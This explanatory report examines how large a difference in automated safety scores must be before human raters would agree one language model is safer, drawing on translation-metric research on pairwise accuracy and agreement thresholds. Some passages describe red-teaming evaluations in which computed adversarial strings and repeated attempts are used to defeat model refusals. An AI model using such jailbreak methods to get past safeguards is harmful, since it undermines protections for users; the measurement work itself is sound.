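# How large a gap in automated safety scores must be before people would agree that one model is safer

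## What does it mean for people to agree with a safety score gap?

AI developers test language models for harmful behaviour before release and publish many of the results as safety scores. A safety score is a single number, computed automatically from a model's answers to a set of test prompts, that is meant to measure how often or how badly the model does harm. The program that grades each answer, called the judge, is usually a second language model or a classifier, which is a model trained only to sort text into harmful and harmless. A judge can grade thousands of answers overnight, cheaply enough for a developer to repeat the test on every new version of a model. People are slower and more expensive, but the score is used in place of their judgement, so it matters whether a difference between two scores corresponds to a difference that people would see.

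Suppose an automated judge marks 30 of model A's answers to 500 prompts as harmful (6%) and 20 of model B's (4%). By this score, B is safer by two percentage points. Would people who read the same answers also say that B is safer?

Gaps of this size are common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with three models, includes results for difficult prompts about sexual content. The unsafe share was 6.0% for the older GPT-5.2 Thinking and 3.4% for the new GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI described the new models as similar to their predecessors except on gore, where the unsafe share was 20.0% for GPT-5.5 and 29.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's description therefore changed somewhere between a gap of 2.6 points and one of 9.2 points.

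### How a safety score is made

A safety score depends first on the set of prompts used. The industry benchmark described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and unsound financial advice. OpenAI builds its hardest sets from conversations in which earlier models responded poorly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary use. A score of 6% therefore means that the model failed on 6% of the prompts in a particular set, and the same model would have a lower failure rate on an easier set.

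The model then answers each prompt. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt on one run and help with it on the next.

The judges that grade answers differ a good deal in what they check for. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on identical answers. The crudest used a list of refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counted any answer without one as harmful. Three were classifiers, and four were prompts that told the language model GPT-4o to grade the text, some with written criteria for harm and some without.

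Many judges rate the degree of harm, so a threshold has to turn each rating into a yes or a no. The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of judge. One of the GPT-4o prompts asked for a rating from 1 to 5. When Wan and colleagues counted every rating of 3 or more as harmful, the rate was 4.6%. When they counted only the maximum rating, as some published work does, the same ratings gave 1.3%. Another judge used a scale from 0 to 10, and its rate hardly changed with the threshold because its ratings clustered at the two ends.

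The last step is an average. In AILuminate it is a plain percentage:

score = (number of unsafe answers ÷ number of all answers) × 100%

A change at any of these steps can change the score even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns readers against comparing its scores with those in earlier cards because policies, graders and datasets have changed. A gap has a clear meaning only when both models took the same test with the same judge and threshold.

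### Violation rate, attack success rate and mean severity

The percentage just described is a violation rate, the share of answers that break a stated policy. A related measure, the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests for which the judge decides the model gave harmful help, usually after someone has disguised or altered the request to get past the model's training. MLCommons, the consortium that runs AILuminate, measures both in its 2025 jailbreak benchmark. It uses the same judge to grade a model's answers to ordinary test prompts and to the same kind of prompts with a jailbreak applied, and reports how much worse the model does under attack.

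Attack success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that sampled 392 answers to each request for one attack and only one answer for the attack it was compared with. If a request succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01, that chance is 0.98 for 392 tries. Comparing one model's rate for a single try with another's rate for 392 tries would therefore show a large gap even if the models were equally safe.

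Mean severity averages the degrees of harm, so it can rank two models differently from the violation rate even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose a judge rates harm from 1 to 5, and ratings of 3 or higher count as violations. In a hundred answers, A gives six rated 3, B gives four rated 5, and the rest are harmless and rated 1. The violation rates are 6% for A and 4% for B, which makes B safer, but the mean severities are 1.12 and 1.16, which makes A safer. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose frequency for *CAREBench*, a test of child-safety risks, because it targets models that often go along with risky requests without producing anything egregious. Three language models rate each answer from 1 to 5, and a threshold converts the result into a failure rate. Frequency is also the more common choice in the field. Of the 76 papers on adversarial testing that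 Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 report attack success rates and 21 report harm scores.

### Agreement on an answer and agreement on a model

People can agree with a judge about a single answer or about which of two models is safer overall. Machine translation researchers call these segment-level and system-level agreement. A team choosing between models A and B needs system-level agreement, which segment-level agreement doesn't reliably predict.

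The experiment by Wan and colleagues shows that an automated judge can find the same safety gap as a human while disagreeing about which answers are harmful. They sent 520 harmful requests to each of two older open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, adding to every request a computed string of characters meant to defeat the model's refusals. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and found 22 harmful answers from Llama-2 (4.2%) and 26 from Llama-3 (5.0%). One GPT-4o judge missed 10 of those 48 answers, about a fifth, and wrongly flagged 12 others. Because its errors nearly cancelled, its rates were 4.4% and 5.2%, with the same order and the same gap as the human labels.

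Two further judges in the experiment agreed equally well with the human labels on single answers, each with a kappa of 0.65. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.) One of them, a GPT-4o prompt, scored both models at 4.6%. The other, the HarmBench classifier, gave Llama-2 4.4% and Llama-3 1.9%. That gap is larger than the one in the opening case and in the opposite direction from the human labels.

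Of the eight judges, three ranked the two models in the same order as people did, four reversed the order, and one tied them. This is weak evidence against the judges, because the human gap was four answers in 520, which chance could easily produce, and most of the judges also put the models within a point of each other. When two models are this close, there may be no firm human verdict for a judge to match.

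### Which people, and what they were asked

The claim that "people would choose B" is incomplete unless we specify which people, what instructions they are given, and how their separate judgements are combined into one choice. In this report, a "human reference" is a human verdict on which of two models is safer, with those three things specified. Published work uses at least four kinds of human reference.

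The simplest kind of human judgment is one rater applying a written criterion, as in the Llama experiment. There, steps towards a weapon counted as harmful even if they would not work, while fake news counted only if it could plausibly do damage. AILuminate instead gave each answer in the data for tuning its judge to three raters and took the majority. A third kind relies on experts who apply a policy. Chouldechova and colleagues treat this expert adjudication as what an attack success rate is meant to estimate, and the automated judge as an often poor substitute. CAREBench used a clinical psychologist for answers about mental illness and emotional dependence, and parents for most of the rest. Finally, raters can see two answers to the same prompt side by side and pick the better one. For a comparison in *SHARD* (2026), a paper on safety training, three crowd workers picked the more harmless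 answer or declared a tie.

These references can disagree about the same two models. In the earlier example, the judge marked 30 answers from A and 20 from B as harmful; here, those answers all fall on different prompts. A single rater marks the same 50 answers as harmful and chooses B. Two more raters join, and both regard 15 of A's answers as obvious jokes, so the majority counts 15 harmful answers from A and 20 from B, and chooses A. An expert then applies a policy that forbids only workable help and sees that ten of B's recipes would fail. That leaves 15 harmful answers from A and 10 from B, so the expert chooses B. In a side-by-side comparison, raters prefer the harmless answer on all 50 of these prompts, which gives B 30 wins and A 20. On the other 450 prompts, both answers are harmless, but raters slightly prefer the way A refuses, by 250 to 200, so A wins the whole comparison by 270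 to 230.

The numbers are invented, but disagreements of this kind are well documented. When a second parent regraded a sample of answers for CAREBench, the two parents agreed on 78% of them. Agreement was no higher for side-by-side choices. Raters disagreed on 29.2% of 120 comparisons; they picked opposite winners in 17.5% of the comparisons, and the remaining disagreements involved ties. Some of the disagreement comes from raters' own standards. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) models the rules that individual raters seem to follow, and separates raters who misread the instructions from those who understood the policy and disagreed with it.

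Ratings also depend on how the task is worded. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, most raters gave lower ratings for harm to themselves than for harm to others, and the size of the difference varied between demographic groups. Raters without expertise may also have no settled view of whether, for example, a passage about reactor design is dangerous. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found harm ratings 100 points apart for prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Adding more raters of the same kind would not necessarily fix this if they all respond to the same surface features.

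A human reference is still useful, but it has to be stated explicitly. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) does this for machine translation. Paid bilingual raters scored each translation from 0 to 100 against the source text, every rater saw the same number of sentences from each system, and the system's human score was the plain average.

### Pairwise accuracy

With a human reference fixed, one can check a score against it. Testing an automatic score in this way is called meta-evaluation, and the unit of the count is the system pair: two models compared on the same test. For each pair, subtract one model's safety score from the other's to get the score gap, and do the same with the human scores to get the human gap. Kocmi and colleagues define the accuracy of an automatic score as

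pairwise accuracy = (number of system pairs in which the score gap and the human gap have the same sign) ÷ (number of all system pairs)

Agreement depends only on the direction of each gap. For example, an automated judge might rate 6%, 4%, 12% and 5% of the answers from models A to D as harmful, while the majority of three human raters finds 3%, 4%, 10% and 2%. The four models form six pairs, and a positive gap means that the first model in the pair gave a larger share of harmful answers.

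| System pair | Score gap (points) | Human gap (points) | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +2 | −1 | no |
| A and C | −6 | −7 | yes |
| A and D | +1 | +1 | yes |
| B and C | −8 | −6 | yes |
| B and D | −1 | +2 | no |
| C and D | +7 | +8 | yes |

The pairwise accuracy is 4/6, or 67%. It depends on the human reference as much as on the judge. If the lone rater's 6% and 4% replace the majority's figures for A and B, the accuracy rises to 5/6, even though the judge's verdicts stay the same.

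Any measure of agreement needs a rule for ties. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) describes the common practice of dropping pairs with tied human scores, while *Ties Matter* (2023) gives a metric credit for correctly predicting a tie. The choice makes little difference when comparing whole translation systems, because averages over many sentences are rarely equal. Safety scores tie more often because they count rare events. For example, three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 table have a perfect score on hateful content.

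### Noise, bias and the size of the gap

A score gap can mislead through noise or through bias. Noise is random error. For example, 500 fresh prompts might give 26 harmful answers from A and 24 from B instead of 30 and 20. Adding prompts reduces noise, but it does not remove bias, which is systematic error. One classifier in the Llama experiment flagged refusals just because they mentioned bombs, and it would keep doing so however many answers it scored. Average human ratings are also noisy. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) treats human ratings as unbiased but noisy and automatic scores as biased but steady. It estimates that in its translation and summarization data, even a perfect score would contradict the recorded human choice on about 5% of pairs.

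A single accuracy figure also hides what the team with the two-point gap most needs to know. In the table, the score and the raters agree on all three pairs with a gap of six points or more, and on one of the three pairs with a gap of two points or less. The 67% describes neither group. What the team needs is a conditional probability:

P(people choose the same model as the score, given that the gap is g)

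If the probability that people agree with a two-point gap (g = 2) were 0.55, the score would be little better than a coin toss, while at 0.95 it would be a fair substitute for asking people. An agreement table lists this probability for each size of gap, and translation researchers have built such tables for their own metrics. Each entry holds for the particular judge, test, human reference and kind of system pairs used to produce it. Successive versions of one model may fail on much the same prompts, while models from different developers may fail in different ways, so people may not be equally likely to agree with a two-point gap in both cases.

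## Why does a high correlation with human ratings say little about small gaps?

For years before they used agreement tables, translation researchers checked an automatic score, or metric, by computing a single correlation between its values and human ratings across a set of translation systems. Much of a high correlation came from systems so far apart in quality that almost any metric would have ranked them correctly. A correlation above 0.9 made a metric look like a safe substitute for people, but it gave little information about how well the metric could rank two nearly equal systems, which is the case researchers usually face.

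### How correlation became the test

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared metrics with human ratings every year since 2007. Research groups submit translation systems, people rate samples of the output, and the organisers calculate how closely each metric's averages follow the human averages.

The organisers have changed their measure several times, as Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) recount in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*. Until 2013 they used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the two rank orders. A metric that swapped two neighbouring systems lost the same credit whether the two were almost equal or far apart. Many WMT systems were almost equal, so this seemed harsh, and in 2014 the organisers switched to Pearson's r:

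r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the average human rating of system i, yᵢ is its average metric score, and x̄ and ȳ are the means over all systems. Pearson's r is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. It accounts for the size of differences, so a mistake about two close systems lowers it very little. The organisers wanted this, but r can therefore stay high even when a metric makes many such mistakes.

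One model far from the rest can also outweigh all the others together, because each model adds the product of its two distances from the mean to the numerator of the correlation formula. Suppose human raters find that four models give harmful answers to 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of prompts, and an automated judge reports 4%, 2%, 5% and 3% for the same models. The correlation is 0, and the judge orders three of the six pairs correctly, the same number as random guessing would on average. If a fifth, badly trained model scores 30% with both the raters and the judge, the correlation rises to 0.99, although the judge is no better at telling the first four apart.

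### What outliers did to the translation results

Real translation data contain such cases. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalysed the 2019 WMT results, in which raters had scored translations from 0 to 100. BLEU, for many years the standard translation metric, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation.

To find outliers, they measured how far each system's human score lay from the median, in units of the typical distance from the median, and removed any system more than 2.5 units away. The more familiar method uses the mean and standard deviation, which outliers distort. They used only human scores to decide what to remove. A system on which the metric and the raters strongly disagree may also look like an outlier, but removing it would hide the metric's errors.

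| Languages | Metric | Systems, before and after | r with all systems | r without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 11, 9 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English to German | BLEU | 22, 20 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German | ESIM | 22, 20 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 22, 20 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 11, 10 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2, which compares a translation directly with the source text, is the extreme case. Its correlation of 0.92 for English to German came almost entirely from giving a low score to one very poor system. Among the other systems, its scores had no linear relation to the human ratings. The outliers also hid a difference between BLEU and ESIM, a neural metric trained for the task. With all 22 systems, BLEU looked nearly as good as ESIM, but without the two outliers, their correlations differed by 0.12.

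Outliers don't always raise a metric's correlation with human ratings. Most metrics scored one weak Gujarati-to-English system too highly, and BLEU's correlation rose when Mathur and colleagues removed it. For Lithuanian to English, the outlier made hardly any difference to BLEU. A published correlation of 0.9 therefore doesn't show by itself whether a metric orders ordinary systems well or cannot order them at all.

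### Correlations over the best few systems

One apparent remedy is to leave out the weak systems and calculate the correlation over the strong ones. *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (2019) tried this. For seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as weaker systems were dropped, and it approached zero or became negative when only the best four remained. Metrics seemed to stop working once translation became good.

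Mathur and colleagues doubted this. They calculated r for each group of four neighbouring systems in the human ranking, from the worst four to the best four, and found that it fluctuated at every level of quality. For German to English, BLEU had a correlation of 1 over the systems ranked second to fifth. Over the top four, which included three of the same systems, the correlation was −1.

Four points are too few for a stable correlation, especially when the human scores are so close that their order may be due to chance. Mathur and colleagues concluded that the data could not show whether metrics get worse as systems get better. They suggested that the correlations were low because the systems were close in quality, not because they were good. If so, a developer comparing two models with similar scores has the same problem whether the models are mediocre or excellent.

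### Two kinds of error

Researchers mostly use metrics to choose between two systems, so Mathur and colleagues then examined all 1,362 pairs of systems in the 2019 data. For each pair, they checked whether the gap in metric scores and the gap in human ratings were each statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would readily produce. A researcher who relies on the metric can make two kinds of error.

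| | People see a difference | People see no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher accepts the metric gap | Correct, if the direction is right | Error: accepts a gap that people do not see |
| Researcher rejects the metric gap | Error: rejects a gap that people do see | Correct |

Both errors were common with BLEU. When the BLEU gap was not significant, people still judged one system better in half the pairs. When it was significant but no larger than 3 points, people saw no significant difference in more than half the pairs. Even with gaps of 3 to 5 points, people judged the two systems similar in quality in about a quarter of the pairs. Most papers at the time reported gains of 1 or 2 points.

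A stricter threshold accepts fewer false improvements but rejects more real ones. Mathur and colleagues found that the threshold for BLEU would have to be very large to accept only real improvements, and close to zero to avoid rejecting real ones. Newer metrics made fewer errors, and the differences they missed were smaller, but they had the same trade-off.

A developer who acts on a gap in safety scores that people do not see is choosing a model for an advantage it may not have. The opposite mistake, dismissing a gap that people do see, means passing over a safer model or releasing a less safe version as though nothing had changed.

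"People see no difference" means only that the ratings, typically 1,500 to 2,500 for each system, did not establish a difference. More ratings might have revealed one, so some of the gaps in the right-hand column could be real but small.

Checking a second metric caught fewer errors than one might hope. BLEU and TER (which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference) shared 80% of their errors. Each of the five metrics compared made more than half of its errors on pairs where the other four were also wrong. Agreement among several metrics that one system is better is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent opinions.

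### Correlation on close pairs only

In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) measured how much wide gaps contribute to a metric's correlation with human ratings. They calculated the correlation using only pairs of systems whose metric scores differed by an amount between a lower and an upper limit. When the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is the size of a typical published improvement, the correlation shows how well the metric agrees with human ratings on the gaps researchers usually use it to judge.

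Deutsch and colleagues surveyed 23 recent papers that used the same news dataset and found an average reported gain of 0.49 points of ROUGE-1, a metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. The systems used to validate ROUGE were much more varied. In one of the two collections of human ratings they studied, the systems formed low, middle and high groups about 5 points apart.

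The correlation they used was Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Thompson and colleagues show that, if there are no ties, it is pairwise accuracy on another scale:

tau = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1

A tau of 0 therefore means 50% accuracy. The table adds the accuracy that each tau implies. SummEval and REALSumm contain human ratings of 100 summaries from each system, with 16 systems in SummEval and 25 in REALSumm. BERTScore is a later metric that uses a language model to compare words by meaning.

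| Collection | Metric | Tau over all pairs | Tau over close pairs | Definition of close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | ROUGE-1 | 0.45 (about 73%) | 0.08 (54%) | gap under 0.5 points |
| REALSumm | ROUGE-1 | 0.73 (about 87%) | 0.0 (50%) | gap under 0.5 points |
| SummEval | BERTScore | 0.77 (about 89%) | 0.42 (71%) | closest 20% of pairs |

On REALSumm, ROUGE-1 ordered about seven in eight of all pairs the same way people did, but it did no better than chance on the small gaps that papers were reporting as progress. When the gaps were large, every metric correlated almost perfectly with human ratings.

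Deutsch and colleagues did not conclude that ROUGE was useless. They compared progress in the field to an optimisation procedure with noisy steps, in which many single improvements are illusory but a long run of them in the same direction probably produces better systems. One small gap therefore deserves much less trust than a gain accumulated over several years.

### How firm are these figures?

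SummEval had very few close pairs. Its 16 systems make 120 pairs, and about a fifth of them, or 24, had a ROUGE-1 gap under 0.5. A tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 ordered 13 of these pairs as people did and 11 the opposite way. If the pairs were independent, a metric that truly agreed with people on 70% of such pairs would do this badly about 7% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater because the pairs share systems and so are not independent.

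Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) had already measured this uncertainty for complete collections in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*. They repeatedly redrew both the systems and the documents and recalculated the correlation each time. For ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words, the 95% interval for tau on SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84. They estimated that the metric could be misordering anywhere from 9% to 54% of pairs of systems. More of this variation came from the choice of systems than of documents, so adding test documents would not have removed most of it.

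Human rankings are unstable too. When Deutsch and colleagues ranked the systems twice from different random samples of the rated documents, the two human rankings had a tau of at most about 0.8 to 0.85. In SummEval, that means roughly ten of the 120 pairs changed order, and the closest pairs are the most likely to switch. Part of the sharp drop in correlation on close pairs may therefore reflect noise in the human ratings rather than errors in the metric.

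A later study of language models as judges removed much of this ambiguity. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared automated rankings of 18 chat models with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between two models' answers. The study excluded every pair of models whose 95% confidence intervals overlapped in the human ratings, so the remaining pairs all had a reasonably firm human order, however close they were.

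The best combinations of judge and prompts reached a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with human ratings over all 18 models. When Gao and colleagues compared only models with similar human ratings, agreement fell sharply for almost every combination. With GPT-4o as the judge on one popular set of prompts, tau fell by 25 points for pairs within about 40 Arena rating points of each other. Human indecision cannot explain much of that fall, because Gao and colleagues had already removed the pairs that people could not separate. The judges are now old, and 18 models provide few close pairs, but the pattern is the same as with word-counting metrics.

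Deutsch and colleagues select close pairs by the gap in the automatic score, while Gao and colleagues select them by the gap in human ratings. The first method suits developers better, since a developer who has no human ratings knows only the automatic gap. An agreement table also has to group pairs by the automatic gap.

### Pairwise accuracy takes over

Pairwise accuracy prevailed as the alternative to correlation. Mathur and colleagues had argued for judging metrics by their decisions about pairs of systems, and Kocmi and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, supplied the data to do this at scale. Their 2.3 million human ratings covered 4,380 translation systems and 232 translation directions, while the annual WMT comparisons covered about 170 systems each. Kocmi and colleagues compared systems only within the same round of human rating, which left 3,344 pairs.

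The team also abandoned correlation because the same metric could have a different range of values in different languages, so a gap of a given size did not mean the same thing for Polish as for Japanese. Pooling the gaps and correlating them with human gaps would have mixed incompatible scales. Using only the direction of each gap avoids this.

COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings, agreed with people on 83.4% of the pairs, and BLEU on 74.6%. On the 1,717 pairs where the human ratings differed significantly, agreement rose to 96.5% for COMET and 88.2% for BLEU. On the other 1,627 pairs, where people had no firm preference, COMET therefore matched the recorded human order about 70% of the time and BLEU about 60%.

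The errors on the 1,717 clearer pairs were more serious than the two errors in the earlier table, because the metric gave the higher score to the system that people had judged worse. BLEU did this on 203 pairs, with a median gap of 1.3 points, which is within the range that researchers had long treated as reliable.

To check whether outliers still influenced the result, Kocmi and colleagues removed both the pairs that people could not separate and those they separated most easily. On the remaining 541 pairs, COMET scored 90.6% and BLEU 74.3%, and the ranking of the metrics hardly changed. WMT adopted pairwise accuracy in the same year, 2021, partly because outliers strongly influence Pearson's r. In 2023 the organisers still gave Pearson's r a quarter of the weight in their overall ranking of metrics, which *GEMBA-MQM* (2023) criticised because some comparisons involved only 12 systems.

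The Microsoft data also show how a metric can look more accurate than it is when developers use it to choose which models people rate. The team used BLEU during development and usually sent a new model to human raters only if its BLEU score had improved. Across 161 pairs of the team's own successive models, BLEU had the highest accuracy of all the metrics, at 99.4%, against 98.1% for COMET. Across 246 pairs that compared a Microsoft model with an outside system, BLEU's accuracy was 90.7% and COMET's was 98.4%. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the team had discarded models that people would have preferred, so raters never saw the pairs on which BLEU was wrong. They acknowledge that the remaining pairs may instead have been easy, since nearly every metric did well on them. A safety team that asks people to examine only the models that pass its automated test could overestimate the test's accuracy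 in the same way.

### What pairwise accuracy still hides

Pairwise accuracy limits the influence of any single outlier, but it still depends on the mix of easy and hard pairs:

overall accuracy = Σ (share of pairs with gap g × accuracy at gap g)

A judge's overall pairwise accuracy depends on which models are being compared. Suppose a judge orders 95% of widely separated pairs correctly and 55% of close ones. Its overall accuracy is 87% if four-fifths of the pairs are widely separated, but 63% if only one-fifth are. Adding the fifth model to the invented example at the start of this section raises pairwise accuracy from 50% to 70%, a smaller distortion than the jump in r from 0 to 0.99. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes the same point about search engines: a more varied set of systems can raise the correlation even if the judge cannot separate the leading ones.

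Some researchers think that critics make too much of errors on close pairs. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking. Each item has a strength θ, and the probability that people prefer i to j is

P(i preferred to j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

People choose the stronger of two items only 52% of the time when the items' strengths differ by 0.1, but 95% of the time when they differ by 3. A judge that picks the weaker of two nearly equal items makes a choice that people make almost half the time, and the mistake barely affects the final ranking. A mistake about items that differ greatly in strength affects it much more. In a simulation, Brocai and Becker gave every judge the same 60% agreement with human choices and varied only which pairs the judges got wrong. The judges that erred on pairs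 that differed greatly produced clearly worse rankings.

They then tested six small language models on school texts and student essays that people had already rated. Each model compared every pair of texts twice, with the order reversed the second time. Models that judged distant pairs more consistently tended to produce better final rankings, with a correlation of 0.90. For close pairs the correlation was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with only 12 results.

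This is a good argument against rejecting a judge for its performance on close pairs when the aim is to rank many items of very different quality. It also supports reporting accuracy by size of gap, as Deutsch and colleagues recommend. Close pairs still matter for a choice between two models, and Brocai and Becker say they will matter more in comparisons of leading models with similar performance. A developer choosing between successive versions of one model has only one pair to order, so there are no distant pairs to offset a mistake.

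## How large must a gap be in machine translation before people agree?

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked in *Navigating the Metrics Maze* how many points must separate two systems on a given metric before people notice a difference. They estimate that people prefer the system with the higher BLEU score in about 64% of pairs when the gap is one point and 77% when it is two. For CometKiwi, the most accurate metric they tested, agreement exceeds 90% at a gap of one point.

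### Grouping pairs by gap

The data came from ToShip23, a private Microsoft collection that extends the company's 2021 human ratings and has almost twice as many system pairs. It contains 6,530 pairs from 6,752 translation systems, covering 94 languages and more than ten kinds of text.

A point means something different on each metric. Gaps on COMET-20, an early version of COMET, are about five times as large as gaps on BLEU, while gaps on another version are about a fifth as large. Rescaling would not make the metrics equivalent, because they also differ in how often people agree with them. Kocmi and colleagues illustrated this with six pairs of systems, picked at random from those with a BLEU gap of about one point in the 2023 WMT data. In one pair, the system that people preferred scored one point lower on BLEU but 16.3 points higher on COMET-20. Human agreement provides a common scale,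 on which gaps on two metrics are equivalent if people agree with both equally often.

To estimate agreement at a gap of 1 BLEU, Kocmi and colleagues took the 300 pairs with BLEU gaps closest to 1 and counted the pairs that people had ranked in the same order as BLEU. If people had agreed on 200 of the 300, the estimate would be 67%. The researchers repeated the count for every gap size and each of ten metrics.

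Using 300 pairs per group is a compromise. In a group of 100, a single pair moves the estimate by a percentage point, and the results vary erratically from one gap to the next. A much larger group would mix gaps of very different sizes. Even groups of 300 cause some mixing at wide gaps, because those are rare. The group around 1 BLEU runs from about 0.9 to 1.1, while the group around 3 BLEU runs from about 2.75 to 3.25. If agreement in a group is 80%, sampling error gives a 95% interval of about 4.5 points either way, and wider if many of the pairs share a system.

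A BLEU gap of about 1.3 points gave 70% agreement with people, and a gap of about 3.5 points gave 80%. Agreement stayed below 90% even at 6 points. CometKiwi, a neural metric that compares a translation with the source text without a human reference translation, reached 90% agreement at about 0.9 points and came close to 100% beyond 2 points.

### From counts to thresholds

Kocmi and colleagues then drew a smooth curve through the estimates for each metric:

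f(x) = φ₁ ÷ (1 + e^(−φ₂x))

Here x is the gap, f(x) is the estimated share of pairs on which people agree with the metric, φ₂ sets how quickly agreement rises, and φ₁ is the level that it approaches at very wide gaps. They chose this S-shaped family because it looked like the data and levels off, and they acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary. Solving the equation for x gives the gap needed for any level of agreement a:

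x = −ln(φ₁ ÷ a − 1) ÷ φ₂

The published thresholds for BLEU imply that φ₁ is about 0.887 and φ₂ about 0.948. For 80% agreement, the formula gives a gap of −ln(0.887 ÷ 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.948, or 2.34 BLEU points.

The table shows the thresholds for five of the ten metrics. The last column gives the approximate value of φ₁, calculated from the published thresholds. chrF compares short sequences of characters with a reference translation, and xCOMET is a larger model related to COMET. The scores of the three neural metrics are multiplied by 100.

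| Metric | 60% agree | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | Ceiling (φ₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | never | never | 89% |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 | never | 93% |
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 1.53 | 96% |
| CometKiwi | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 1.18 | 99% |
| xCOMET | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.99 | 2.74 | 99% |

A team that wants people to agree with nine in ten of its decisions can use CometKiwi and accept only gaps of at least 0.85. No BLEU gap would give the same assurance. Kocmi and colleagues claim only that a COMET-22 gap of 0.56 is about as trustworthy as a gap of 2.34 BLEU points. They do not promise 80% agreement whenever COMET-22 shows that gap, though the table might suggest it.

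### The two ends of the curve

As the gap grows, e^(−φ₂x) shrinks towards zero and f(x) approaches φ₁. A ceiling of 89% means that people would still choose the system with the lower BLEU score in about one pair in nine, however large the gap. Inconsistent raters cannot account for much of this, because CometKiwi's ceiling on the same ratings is about 99%. Much of it is probably bias, since a system can lose BLEU points for correct translations that are worded differently from the reference. The ceiling's exact height is less certain because it depends on the widest gaps, where there are the fewest pairs.

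The other end of the curve has a flaw. At a gap of zero, e^(−φ₂x) equals 1, so f(0) is φ₁ ÷ 2. For BLEU that is about 44%, which would mean that people disagree with the metric more often than they agree when it can barely separate two systems. Nothing in the data requires this. A metric that gives two systems the same score favours neither of them, so agreement should approach 50% as the gap closes. The formula starts at half its ceiling, and any ceiling below 100% therefore pushes the starting point below chance. This is also why the full table lists a gap of 0.27 BLEU as equivalent to a coin toss. A curve with a fixed start would avoid the problem, for instance:

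f(x) = ½ + (c − ½) × (1 − e^(−kx))

This curve begins at 50% and rises to a ceiling c, and k sets how fast it rises. The flaw hardly affects CometKiwi, whose curve starts at about 49.5%, but for a weak metric the flaw distorts the estimates at small gaps, where most decisions are made.

The BLEU curve also fits poorly in the middle. It reaches 80% agreement at 2.34 points, but the groups of 300 pairs did not reach 80% until about 3.5 points, where the curve is at about 86%. A researcher who relied on the published threshold would therefore accept some gaps that had less than 80% agreement in the data. The CometKiwi curve fits closely, reaching 90% agreement at 0.85, compared with about 0.9 for the groups. The thresholds are thus less precise than the table's two decimal places suggest, especially for metrics with low ceilings.

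### Do the thresholds hold on other data?

Kocmi and colleagues tested their thresholds on 1,414 public system pairs from the 2022 and 2023 WMT comparisons. These had different source texts and kinds of writing, and some of the human scores came from a different rating method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In MQM, annotators mark each error, and the score depends on the number and severity of the errors. The team used the ToShip23 curve to predict the level of agreement for every metric gap. At each predicted level, they took the 300 pairs with the closest predictions and counted how often people had agreed.

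People agreed more often when the predicted agreement was higher, but the predictions were consistently off for some metrics. People agreed with COMET-22 more often than its curve predicted, and agreed with COMET-QE-21, an older version that works without reference translations, much less often than predicted. Overall accuracy moved in the same directions. COMET-22 rose from 78.6% on all ToShip23 pairs to 84.7% on 249 pairs from WMT 2023, while COMET-QE-21 fell from 76.8% to 69.5%. The test was fairly coarse, because a group of 300 is more than a fifth of the public pairs and must include a wide range of gaps. Still, it shows that a threshold can be too strict or too lenient on new data, depending on the metric.

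Translation into and out of English gave similar curves, but the languages involved mattered for some metrics. For pairs involving Chinese, Japanese or Korean, chrF's curve differed from its usual one, while CometKiwi's changed little.

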